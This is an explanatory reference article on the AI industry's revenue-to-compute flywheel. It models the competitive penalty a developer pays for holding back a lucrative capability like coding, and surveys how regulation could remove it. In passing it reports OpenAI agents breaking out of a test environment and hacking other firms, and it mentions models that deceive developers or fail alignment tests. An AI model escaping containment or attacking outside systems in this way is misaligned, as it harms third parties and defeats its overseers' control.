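# Measures that could weaken the revenue-to-compute flywheel for all AI developers at once

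## Why does giving up a lucrative capability cost a developer compute?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. They compete for compute, the processing capacity used to train, test and run AI models. In the revenue-to-compute flywheel, revenue pays for compute, compute improves the models, and better models bring in more revenue.

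The flywheel matters for AI safety because customers may pay heavily for an ability that a cautious developer would rather advance slowly. Coding is the obvious example, since a model that writes good code can also find security flaws and help build its successor. A developer that holds back such an ability alone loses compute and market position to rivals that continue, and this loss is the competitive penalty. Common measures, which affect all competing developers at once, might remove it. The candidates are binding regulation, agreements among developers, government-funded compute, and investors who put a mission before returns.

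A developer can hold a capability back without banning it, by assigning fewer researchers to it, spending less training compute on it, or releasing it some months after it is ready. A company that did this with coding would still sell a model that writes code, but the model would be weaker than its competitors' models, or equally good but released later.

### The four links

A model's capabilities determine what its developer can sell, and Anthropic's history is the clearest example. *Anthropic's IPO*, in Daily Sabah, traced the company's rise to an early focus on training its models for coding, which attracted business customers who pay by use. Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, then reached $16.29 billion in the first six months of 2026. OpenAI has pursued the same customers. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that coding software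 was part of the reason OpenAI grew faster in the summer of 2026, as Financial Express reported in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates*.

A lead of this kind doesn't last long. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, that more than 80% of its latest quarterly revenue came from models less than six months old. *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, published by Yeni Şafak, also cited an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by only about four months. On those numbers, a developer that stopped improving its models for six months would be competing with free models as good as its own. The 80% figure probably overstates the danger, though, because customers move to the newest Claude when it appears, and many would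 have kept paying for the old one if it hadn't.

Revenue turns into funding in two ways, one of which is the income a developer keeps. Tom's Hardware calculated in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic had about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, and about 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. At that margin, 10% less revenue would have left the company with about $1.1 billion less to spend, which is up to 18% of what it put into training, research and internal use over the same six months.

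Giving up a lucrative capability can also reduce a developer's compute by weakening investors' confidence, and here the sums are far larger. Anthropic had $131 billion in cash before its listing, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and a half-year bill for compute and infrastructure of about $9 billion. Its share sale in November raised about $79.4 billion more. A developer with that much cash can survive a bad year, but investors provided the money because they expected growth, and they watch for it. Estimates of Anthropic's value fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to roughly $1.5 trillion in late October, as its quarterly growth slowed and AI shares in general fell.

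Developers must book much of their compute years in advance, before they know how much customers will use, as The Indian Express explained in *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*. Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, and a New York Times tally that includes conditional deals reaches $807 billion. Tom's Hardware estimated that the five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, which is about $67 billion a year at that rate. The company therefore has to keep growing to pay for what it has ordered, and most of those bills fall due even if it decides to go slower on coding.

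Developers then turn compute into capability, mostly through research and training. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool and has more demand than it can serve, so using chips to serve customers leaves fewer for training the next model.

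A developer that neglected coding would also slow its own research directly, even if no customer or investor reacted. Anthropic, for example, has disclosed that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's internal code. Fully replacing the lost revenue would not remove this part of the penalty.

### How much money is going round

Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). This is the most reliable revenue figure for any company whose only business is frontier models, because it comes from a filing the company is legally responsible for, though interim figures in such filings are normally unaudited.

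OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. Public estimates instead give its run rate, a projection of a full year's revenue from a month or a quarter, and these have been unreliable. At the end of September, unnamed sources put the run rate near $70 billion. BusinessToday, in *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*, later reported that it was roughly $50 billion. According to the article, investors had reached the higher figure by adding the 70% growth OpenAI had told them about to an August figure of $40 billion and applying Anthropic's counting method, which OpenAI does not use. Anthropic's own run rate was $65 billion at the end of July. Nobody outside the two companies can compare these figures exactly, and no auditor has checked either run rate.

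The companies that build the data centres plan to spend the most. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) added up the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned for 2026. The total was more than $640 billion in January, $720 to $745 billion in July and $720 to $740 billion in October, after Microsoft trimmed its plan because suppliers were late with capacity. These are management forecasts, and they cover general cloud computing as well as frontier training. OpenAI's plans are vaguer. The News reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue hits $25 billion milestone amid global adoption surge* that the company had a target of about $600 billion in total spending through 2030. Its revenue was then running at $25 billion a year.

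### Why Google and Meta are less exposed

Anthropic gets substantially all of its revenue from AI tools, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, took $82 billion of its $127.5 billion third-quarter revenue from advertising, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. If Google's models fell behind at coding for a year, search advertising would still pay for chips. Google is also a leading shareholder in Anthropic and sells it computing capacity, so it earns something even when a coding customer prefers Claude. Meta lacks that second source of income but has its own advertising business to draw on.

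Google and Meta can lag for longer than OpenAI or Anthropic can, but they have lost some of the freedom that advertising used to give them. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than the cash their businesses generated. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* found that only Microsoft generated enough cash to cover its own spending. Meta's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, turned negative for the first time since it went public in 2012. Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Companies that raise money on this scale also have to persuade investors.

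### Signs that developers feel the penalty

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) listed among the signatories Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. According to The Decoder, they asked the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, should that become necessary, because no company or country can do so alone. They did not ask for a pause. They described the obstacle as "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters his company had helped with the wording.

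These people know the industry from inside, and calling for restraints on it may not please their shareholders. But a company that wants to continue anyway has good reason to blame its competitors. The statement also didn't include an estimate of how strong the pressure is.

Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is better evidence, because the company gave something up. In 2023 it had promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures could not keep up, with no exception for what rivals were doing. Senator Bernie Sanders quoted that promise in a letter to the developers, which thezvi reprinted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Under the revised policy, Anthropic will delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

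Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that all the developers "succumb to the incentives". He added that they had brought the race on themselves by stalling regulation for years.

A dispute with the Pentagon at about the same time showed, on a small scale, how rivals can take business that one developer gives up. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department cut its use of the model. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks. But Claude climbed to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days, so the refusal also won Anthropic some customers. The dispute was about limits on use and did not make Anthropic's models less capable.

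The plainest statement of the penalty is in Anthropic's prospectus, where the company warned investors that its own precautions "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that accept no such limits. The warning carries less weight because it appears in some 94 pages of risks, and lawyers list every risk they can think of in such documents.

### Signs that the penalty is smaller than claimed

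OpenAI slowed its model development in 2026, but its revenue kept rising. Altman said that a July incident, in which the company's own AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked other firms, forced it to pause model training. In late September OpenAI shelved the launch of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Its revenue run rate climbed from $25 billion at the end of February to roughly $50 billion in September. The correction described above lowered the level of revenue but did not change the upward trend.

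The timing weakens this point considerably. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026), news of the shelved model came on 28 September and the report of 70% growth on 29 September, so the growth cannot reflect the decision to shelve it. During the summer OpenAI was selling models it had trained before the pause. It is also unclear how much OpenAI gave up in September. Its head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the new model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want, and a model that strays from its instructions is a poor product as well as a risky one.

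Anthropic was slowing down as well as OpenAI. It held back the training of a new base model for more than a month to protect it better against theft, Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. A developer loses less by pausing when its nearest rival pauses too.

Investors' behaviour partly supports this. Two months after Amodei publicly urged the whole industry to slow down, orders for Anthropic's shares came to nearly seven times the number on offer, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. On the day of the listing he promised that Anthropic would pace its training for "as long as is necessary", and the shares rose by more than a third. But thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic does not intend to pace the frontier on its own and regards most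 of that work as a matter for the whole industry. If so, investors were not buying shares in a company that plans to fall behind.

Unmet demand also protects a developer's revenue. While demand exceeds what Anthropic can serve, it could lose some customers to a better coding model and replace them with others who are waiting. Its revenue wouldn't fall until there were no more waiting customers to replace those who left.

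Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, denies that the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by continuing no matter what the others do. He thinks the danger is now great enough that stopping alone is rational, and that each developer that stops makes it easier for the next to follow. If he is right about that, the penalty for stopping first would not last long. thezvi, who quotes him, thinks the argument depends on how great the danger is and is not yet persuaded that it is great enough.

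None of these episodes shows what happens when a developer chooses to give up a lucrative capability. OpenAI and Anthropic paused whole models over security or misbehaviour, and neither chose to be worse at coding while the other pressed on. The closest case was involuntary. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's models slipped relative to OpenAI's, in thezvi's judgement, and its quarterly growth fell from 145% to 45%, though he notes that some people blame the season. Growth of 45% in three months is still fast, but that was only one quarter, and Anthropic was trying to catch up. Anthropic links the revenue it earns today to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier, so if a developer chose to lag in 2026, the compute it lost as a result might not show in its accounts until 2027 or 2028.

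## What must a measure change for that penalty to disappear?

A common measure can slow every developer, remove the disadvantage of the one that holds back, or do both. If a tax halves what every developer can spend on compute, the whole industry slows down, but a developer that has given up coding revenue is as far behind as before. If an investor replaces that developer's lost revenue, it keeps up with its rivals and nobody slows down.

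*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms, each with a profit of exp(α × its own capability − β × its rival's capability), where α is larger than β. If one firm alone forgoes a unit of capability, the logarithm of its profit falls by α. If both firms forgo a unit, the logarithm of each firm's profit falls by only α − β, because neither takes business from the other. A common slowdown therefore still lowers both firms' profits, but it puts neither behind.

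*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a similar distinction. In its model, three AI companies choose how much of their compute to spend on making models more capable, between the arrival of AI that automates machine learning engineering and the arrival of AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They compete for a commercial prize, and a company's odds of winning depend only on how much earlier or later than the others it finishes. A one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. When the companies race, they spend half their compute on research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the risk falls to 6%.

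But the prize still rewards whoever finishes first, so under the common rule each company would gain by speeding up again. When Gan instead awards the prize by lottery, regardless of finishing dates, the companies slow down even though no rule limits their speed. They take 55 months and run a 12% risk.

The share of the improvement that comes from removing the contest depends heavily on the assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their compute on research. In this main case, removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. The share falls to 69% if the risk at full speed is 25%. In the main case, it falls to 39% if Gan first makes each company count all the danger it creates and then removes the contest.

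Neither model covers a developer that gives up one lucrative capability and continues to compete using its other products. Gan's model also omits customer revenue from the companies' payoffs, so it does not include the flywheel.

### A model of two developers

The model below is this reference's own illustration, and its inputs are assumptions rather than estimates. Developers A and B start out equal. A then forgoes a capability worth a share s of its revenue, and B does not. A's revenue relative to B's is

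(1 − s) · c^e

where c is A's compute relative to B's, and e is how strongly compute feeds revenue. With e = 0.5, for example, a developer needs four times the compute to double its revenue.

Both developers spend the same fraction of their revenue on compute, so in the next cycle c equals the revenue ratio of the last one. Suppose that s is 0.2 and e is 0.5. A's revenue falls to 0.8 of B's, so A can buy only 0.8 as much compute. Its models get worse relative to B's, its revenue falls again, and c goes to 0.72, then 0.68. It settles where a further cycle changes nothing, which is at

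c = (1 − s)^(1/(1 − e))

or 0.64 in this case. A gave up 20% of its revenue and ended up with 36% less revenue and compute than B. With e = 0.8 the same sacrifice leaves A with about 0.33 of B's compute. If e is 1 or more, c never settles and A keeps falling further behind.

The result depends heavily on e, which nobody seems to have measured. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) calls for more research on how revenue grows with compute, and notes that gaps in compute may shrink if the revenue from scaling up has a limit. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) assumes that each further improvement in a model adds less to what customers will pay, which would favour a lower e. But it acknowledges that someone who expects AI to be exceptionally transformative might assume the opposite, and it treats the developer as a monopolist.

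The companies' published accounts don't settle the question. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2025 at more than $20 billion and its compute at about 1.9 gigawatts, but one year of figures isn't enough to tell how revenue responds to compute. Anthropic's filing allows a comparison over time. Its compute bill rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion a year later, while its revenue rose fourteenfold, according to Tom's Hardware. Taken at face value, those figures imply that e is about 2, in which case A would never stop falling behind. That estimate is almost certainly too high, because demand for AI was growing for every developer, whereas e measures what extra compute gives one developer over another.

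### Six kinds of measure in the model

The table shows where A ends up under each kind of measure when s is 0.2 and e is 0.5.

| Measure | A's compute relative to B's | A's revenue relative to B's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ban on the capability for both | 1 | 1 |
| Proportional tax on compute | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Absolute cap that both can afford | 1 | 0.80 |
| Levy that reduces compute to its square root | 0.86 | 0.74 |
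| Equal public grant, 10% of what B buys | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Equal public grant, 100% of what B buys | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Investor who makes up A's shortfall | 1 | 0.80 |

A ban removes the penalty because B loses the same 20% of revenue as A. Both have less to spend, so the ban also slows the industry. An agreement between A and B to give up the capability would have the same effect for as long as both complied.

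A proportional tax does not change the ratio of A's compute to B's. A tax that takes 30% of each developer's compute budget multiplies both budgets by 0.7, which cancels out in the ratio. Even if the tax were very high, A would still have 0.64 times as much compute as B.

An absolute cap gives A and B equal compute if it is low enough for A to reach on its smaller revenue. A higher cap would hold back only B and narrow the gap without closing it. Even under a low cap, B earns 25% more than A. It cannot spend the difference on compute, but it could hire A's researchers or save the money until the cap ends.

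A levy can fall more heavily on large buyers without setting a maximum. In the example, a developer with four times the revenue can buy only twice the compute, so it pays twice as much for each chip. Even this steep levy leaves A 14% short.

Public grants narrow the gap because the same amount of compute is a larger proportional increase for the smaller developer, but they are expensive. If a government gave each developer as much compute as B buys for itself, A would have 0.87 of B's total. The grant would also double B's compute, so unlike a tax or a cap, it would speed up the industry.

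An investor can keep A level with B by paying for the compute that A's revenue no longer covers. This costs 20% of B's compute spending in every cycle, and A never stops needing it. An investor who arrives after A has fallen to 0.64 must pay 36% in the first cycle to bring it level again. If B's compute bill matched Anthropic's in the first half of 2026, 20% would be about $1.8 billion every six months. If the bill were the $103 billion a year that Anthropic's largest deals may cost once suppliers deliver, 20% would be about $21 billion a year.

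Helping a cautious developer keep up with its competitors does not necessarily make the industry safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), a model of competing developers who buy compute and spend on safety, supports subsidies for a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its competitors, but finds that subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often reduces overall safety. A funder would therefore need to know how much more safety-conscious the developer is than its competitors.

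### A slower industry can lengthen the lag

A proportional tax doesn't change A's share of compute, but it can put A further behind in time. The lag is roughly the time B's compute took to grow from A's present level to B's present level. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario in which compute doubles every six months. At that rate, a developer with 0.64 times B's compute is 3.9 months behind. If a tax slows growth so that compute doubles only once a year, the lag becomes 7.7 months, while the ratio stays at 0.64.

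Whether this harms A depends on what customers pay for. If they compare the models on sale today, A is no worse off, because the quality gap is the same. If the market rewards whoever reaches a given quality first, A is worse off. Under the contest formula in Gan's paper on prizes, B's odds of beating A would be about 1.3 to 1 with the shorter lag and 1.8 to 1 with the longer one. Real markets probably reward both current quality and being first. Anthropic's dependence on its newest models suggests that a lag of nearly eight months would be dangerous, though in a slower industry customers would presumably keep paying for older models longer.

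A developer that wants to catch up may also need more time than its lag suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a paper about pacts between countries, models a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower in this model needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as the gap closes.

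### What the two-developer model leaves out

The model understates the penalty because it leaves out the revenue B would gain from customers A turns away. Many of them would go to B, as the Pentagon went to OpenAI after Anthropic refused some military uses. If B gained every dollar that A gave up, A's revenue would start at 0.8 against B's 1.2, and A's compute would settle at 0.44 of B's rather than 0.64.

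The model also leaves out talent, data and algorithmic progress. B's coding customers might give it data that A doesn't have. Researchers might leave a developer that is falling behind, though some might join A because it is cautious. Better algorithms let a developer do more with the same compute, and when they spread from B to A, they shrink the penalty. Rivals can also learn from a developer's products. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including other AI developers that trained their models on Claude's answers.

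Outside funding breaks the link between revenue and compute, at least for a time. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's compute costs were 201% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% a year later, so its compute was not a fixed fraction of revenue. At the end of June 2026 the company still held most of the $141.1 billion it had raised from investors, as thezvi noted. A developer with that much cash could cover A's shortfall for several years. Google and Meta could cover it from advertising revenue.

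Real developers also face more than one rival. In Gan's model of the commercial prize, each company spends 11% of its compute on research when two are racing, 50% when three are, and 95%, the most the model allows, when four or five are. The share rises because each additional competitor gives a company another rival to win the prize from. The increase also depends partly on Gan's assumption that an extra company adds nothing to the total danger at a given pace.

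Finally, A and B care only about money, but real developers may also fear a catastrophe. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that this fear can change what a measure must achieve. He imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. The risk of extinction is 50% if a country builds it first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. Each country then wants to rush if the other does, but may well prefer to hold back if the other holds back. Such a country needs compensation less than it needs assurance that its competitor will also hold back.

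Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion for firms. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, both racing and pacing are stable when it is intermediate, and only pacing is stable when it is high. So the penalty may not have to fall to zero if developers believe the danger is serious. Carlsmith accepts that some developers may not believe the danger is serious and will rush whatever the others do. For them, a measure would have to remove the gain from continuing.

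### Four tests for a measure

A measure must first act on the difference between developers. A ban does so directly, while a cap or a steep levy limits what the richer developer can do with its extra revenue. A duty that applies equally to everyone but preserves the reward for getting ahead may even speed up the race. When every company in Gan's model had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the racing companies raised their research share from 50% to 75% and left no compute for customers. The risk fell from 75% to 54%, whereas the same safety spending under a common rule on research brought it to 4%. Real developers need paying customers, so they would not put all their remaining compute into research.

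The measure must also reach every serious rival. If a ban binds developers A and B but not a third, C, then A and B stay level with each other, but both settle at 0.64 of C's compute. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Gan, however, finds that if one company of three slows to the common pace, the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets 27% of the risk reduction that a rule for all three would bring.

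Foreign rivals are the hardest for a measure to reach. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, so if a national measure didn't cover foreign developers, they might soon catch up. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation because national governments already have the authority to impose it, but no body has similar authority over countries.

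Somebody must be able to check compliance. If A complies while B secretly keeps developing the capability, A loses ground without knowing it. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when a firm's capabilities become visible only after a delay, because the firm can build a lead before its rival responds. A regulator can see what a developer sells far more easily than what it uses internally, which is a problem for coding because that capability is valuable both to sell and to use internally.

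Checks can deter cheating without being perfect, however. In one example in Gan's paper on agreements, a 32% chance of discovering a secret advance in time is enough to make cheating no better than complying, because discovery restarts the race and the cheat loses the benefits of cooperation. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, so a government that wanted to be safe from being overtaken would need much stricter monitoring.

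The measure also has to last. Once a ban or cap ends, A falls back towards 0.64, reaching 0.72 after two cycles. Anthropic reports 12 to 18 months between buying capacity and earning revenue from it. If each cycle takes that long, two cycles take two to three years. B could shorten this by ordering chips before the measure expires.

Some measures become harder to keep up the longer they run. In Gan's example of a pause between two countries, compute keeps growing while neither country advances its capabilities. A follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to reach the leader, but one that cheats after two years needs only 5.7. As the leader's time to react shrinks, it needs more monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules the agreement out from the start.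 Gan had no evidence for the values the countries place on survival and control, so these end dates are only illustrative, but the shrinking reaction time does not depend on those values.

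## Would laws on what models may do or how they are tested remove the penalty?

In the two-developer model, a ban on the lucrative capability removes the penalty because B loses the same revenue as A. Few AI laws include such a ban. Most require developers to test their models and publish the results, and some proposals would also let a government stop a release.

### How each design acts on the flywheel

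Enforcing a ban on selling models that write software would require a regulator to define that capability, but not to count chips or judge how safe a model is. Defining it would be hard, because a model that can explain a program or operate a computer can usually write code too.

A ban that treats developers equally can still hurt some more than others. Anthropic would lose far more than Google from a ban on coding, for example. If coding brings in 20% of one developer's revenue and 40% of another's, and e is 0.5, the second developer's compute settles at 0.56 of the first's after the ban. So the developer that depends most on a capability has the strongest reason to fight a ban on it, even if it also worries about the capability.

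A ban on sales also does not restrict internal use. B could keep a coding model for its own researchers and use it to build the next one, while A, if it had slowed all its work on coding, would have nothing as good. Their revenue would be equal, but B's research would go faster. Both would also look for the next thing that customers pay heavily for and compete over it as before.

Release approval only delays the penalty, because the developer may sell the model once a regulator is satisfied with it. While the regulator holds back B's coding model, B earns nothing from it and A loses no ground. After approval, B collects the revenue and the penalty returns.

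A predictable wait changes very little. If every model spends two months in review, each one reaches customers two months late but is also replaced two months late. B loses two months of extra revenue once, when the system starts, and after that it earns what it would have earned, two months later.

Refusals matter more. Suppose that the regulator keeps the capability off the market for a fraction h of the time. In the two-developer model, A's compute relative to B's then settles at

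c = ((1 − s) / (1 − hs))^(1/(1 − e))

If s is 0.2 and e is 0.5, A ends up with 71% of B's compute when h is 0.25 and 79% when h is 0.5. A matches B only when h is 1, which amounts to a ban. These figures overstate how much approval narrows the gap, since B could normally keep selling an older version that the regulator had already approved.

Approval might also help A if regulators cleared cautious developers faster. If A had gone slowly on hacking-related abilities, it might win approval in weeks while B spent months on safeguards. But the regulator would be judging risk, and B could lower the risk of a very capable model by blocking dangerous requests or restricting who may use it. B would then keep the capability and most of the revenue.

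Duties to test, audit and disclose do not take revenue away from any developer. B pays its auditors and keeps selling code. If the duties cost each developer an illustrative $50 million a year, that would be about 0.3% of Anthropic's compute bill at its early-2026 rate. A would still have about 0.64 times as much compute as B, or slightly less because the same fixed cost takes a larger share of A's smaller budget.

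Disclosure could still weaken the penalty indirectly. Customers who read that a model had deceived its developer might buy a different model, and mandatory reports on unreleased models would help rivals check that they were all holding back. Customers have shown little sign so far of reacting strongly, since OpenAI's revenue kept growing after the July hacking incident.

### Two rules that removed products

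China's rules on human-like AI services come close to a natural experiment, because several large competitors withdrew the same product within weeks of each other. The internet regulator published the rules on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. CGTN (2026) reported that they ban companies from offering virtual companions or romantic partners to minors. Services for adults remain legal, but their providers must carry out safety assessments and take steps against addiction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), and must warn users against relying too heavily on the service.

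The companies went further than the rules required. On 4 July Alibaba and ByteDance told users they would shut down the features for building and chatting with custom AI characters (Caixin, *Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules*, 2026). Tencent had pulled a similar feature from its Yuanbao app in June (The Next Web, 2026). Alibaba and ByteDance both blamed uncertainty about the new rules (Yicai Global, *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*), and they switched the features off on 15 July. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that millions of users had built relationships with these characters.

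A vague rule therefore had much the same effect as a ban. Many users were angry, but they could not switch to another of the three big apps, so none of the three lost users to the others by complying. A smaller company willing to do the safety assessments could presumably still serve adults.

Alibaba and ByteDance gave up a product and some users' attention, but probably very little of the money that pays for their compute. The custom characters were one feature of general-purpose assistants, and both companies kept the models behind the characters. The rules also don't cover workplace and productivity agents, which are closer to what business customers pay for.

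The European Union's ban on AI-generated intimate imagery, which applies from 2 December 2026, is a clearer prohibition. Under the ban, a developer that refuses to make such images no longer loses customers to a competitor that lawfully sells them in the EU. The ban is part of the EU's AI Act, which covers foreign companies that sell in Europe and allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, 7% would be about $4.7 billion.

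It is too early to measure the ban's effect on revenue, but it will probably be almost nothing for most frontier developers, because they earn their money from programmers and office workers. Legislators can ban intimate imagery fairly easily, since few respectable customers would defend it. Almost every large company would oppose a ban on coding models.

### What the frontier laws require

The laws written specifically for frontier developers consist almost entirely of duties to assess and report. Whether a developer is covered usually depends on how many operations, or basic arithmetic steps, went into training its model.

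| Law or bill | Whom it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with further duties above 10^25 operations | Technical documentation and a summary of training data; for the largest models, also risk assessment, testing, incident reports and security |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties reserved for those with revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers |
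| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers, much as in California | A published safety framework and incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Annual independent safety audits |
| FRONTIER Act, a federal bill | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Reports on models and incidents; audits and continuous outside assessment for the higher tiers |

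The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, so it can stop a dangerous product after release, but developers do not need its approval beforehand.

In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) calls the Illinois statute the first in the country to require annual independent safety audits of frontier developers. She adds that California will soon certify the evaluators who work with them. California also has rules on automated decision-making that take effect on 1 January 2027, but they mostly concern companies that use AI to make decisions about people.

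Trahan and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026. Its duties would grow with the size of the developer, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on its capabilities and risks, and tell the government about critical safety incidents such as the theft or loss of control of a model.

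A large developer would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for an independent audit every year. The bill defines "large" as gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development, measured over 36 months. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and spending above $10 billion would also have to retain a government-licensed verification organisation and give it access to unredacted records at any time. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was several times that $5 billion threshold.

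The bill's only provision that goes beyond disclosure would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident to which the model materially contributed. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90. The Secretary could renew the final order only by showing again that the danger remained.

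This power covers internal use, which most release rules do not. But it applies to one model at a time, so it could increase the competitive penalty. A developer that found and reported a serious danger in its own model might lose the use of that model for months while rivals kept selling similar ones. That gives every developer a reason not to search thoroughly for dangers. The verification organisations would partly address this, because they would have to refer an imminent risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, regardless of the developer's wishes.

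A developer that defied an order would face a fine of up to $10 million a day. Anthropic took in about $183 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the maximum fine would be about 5.5% of its revenue. A developer that considered only money might prefer paying the fine to obeying the order. The bill would also make wilful violations a crime, which executives would probably take more seriously.

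Trahan is rewriting the bill. The new version would place embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with lasting, employee-like access, inside the largest developers. It would also extend incident reporting to near misses. The government could order specific fixes or pause a model if its developer failed to adequately reduce a catastrophic risk. Trahan says the risk would no longer have to be imminent. Politico reported that the new version also requires disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

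The other big change concerns preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and was written with the California, New York and Illinois laws in mind. On 19 November Trahan switched to "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal one would survive and weaker ones would be overridden, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Her office had not released the full text by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

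A federal floor matters for the penalty because it lets a state try stronger rules. If California made release approval a condition of selling there, every developer would have to obey or leave a very large market. A state would be a poor place to start a ban on coding, though, because it can control what companies sell to its residents more easily than what they build elsewhere.

None of the frontier laws specifies which capabilities developers should build. The audits of recursive self-improvement come closest, because a model's coding skill is a large part of what makes it useful for AI research. They would require a developer to describe that work and have an outsider check it, but the developer could then continue.

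The FRONTIER Act's test of acceptable risk may favour lucrative capabilities. In the July version, the test is whether a developer has done enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A coding model that millions of people use has large benefits, so an assessor could accept more risk from it than from a model that nobody wants to buy.

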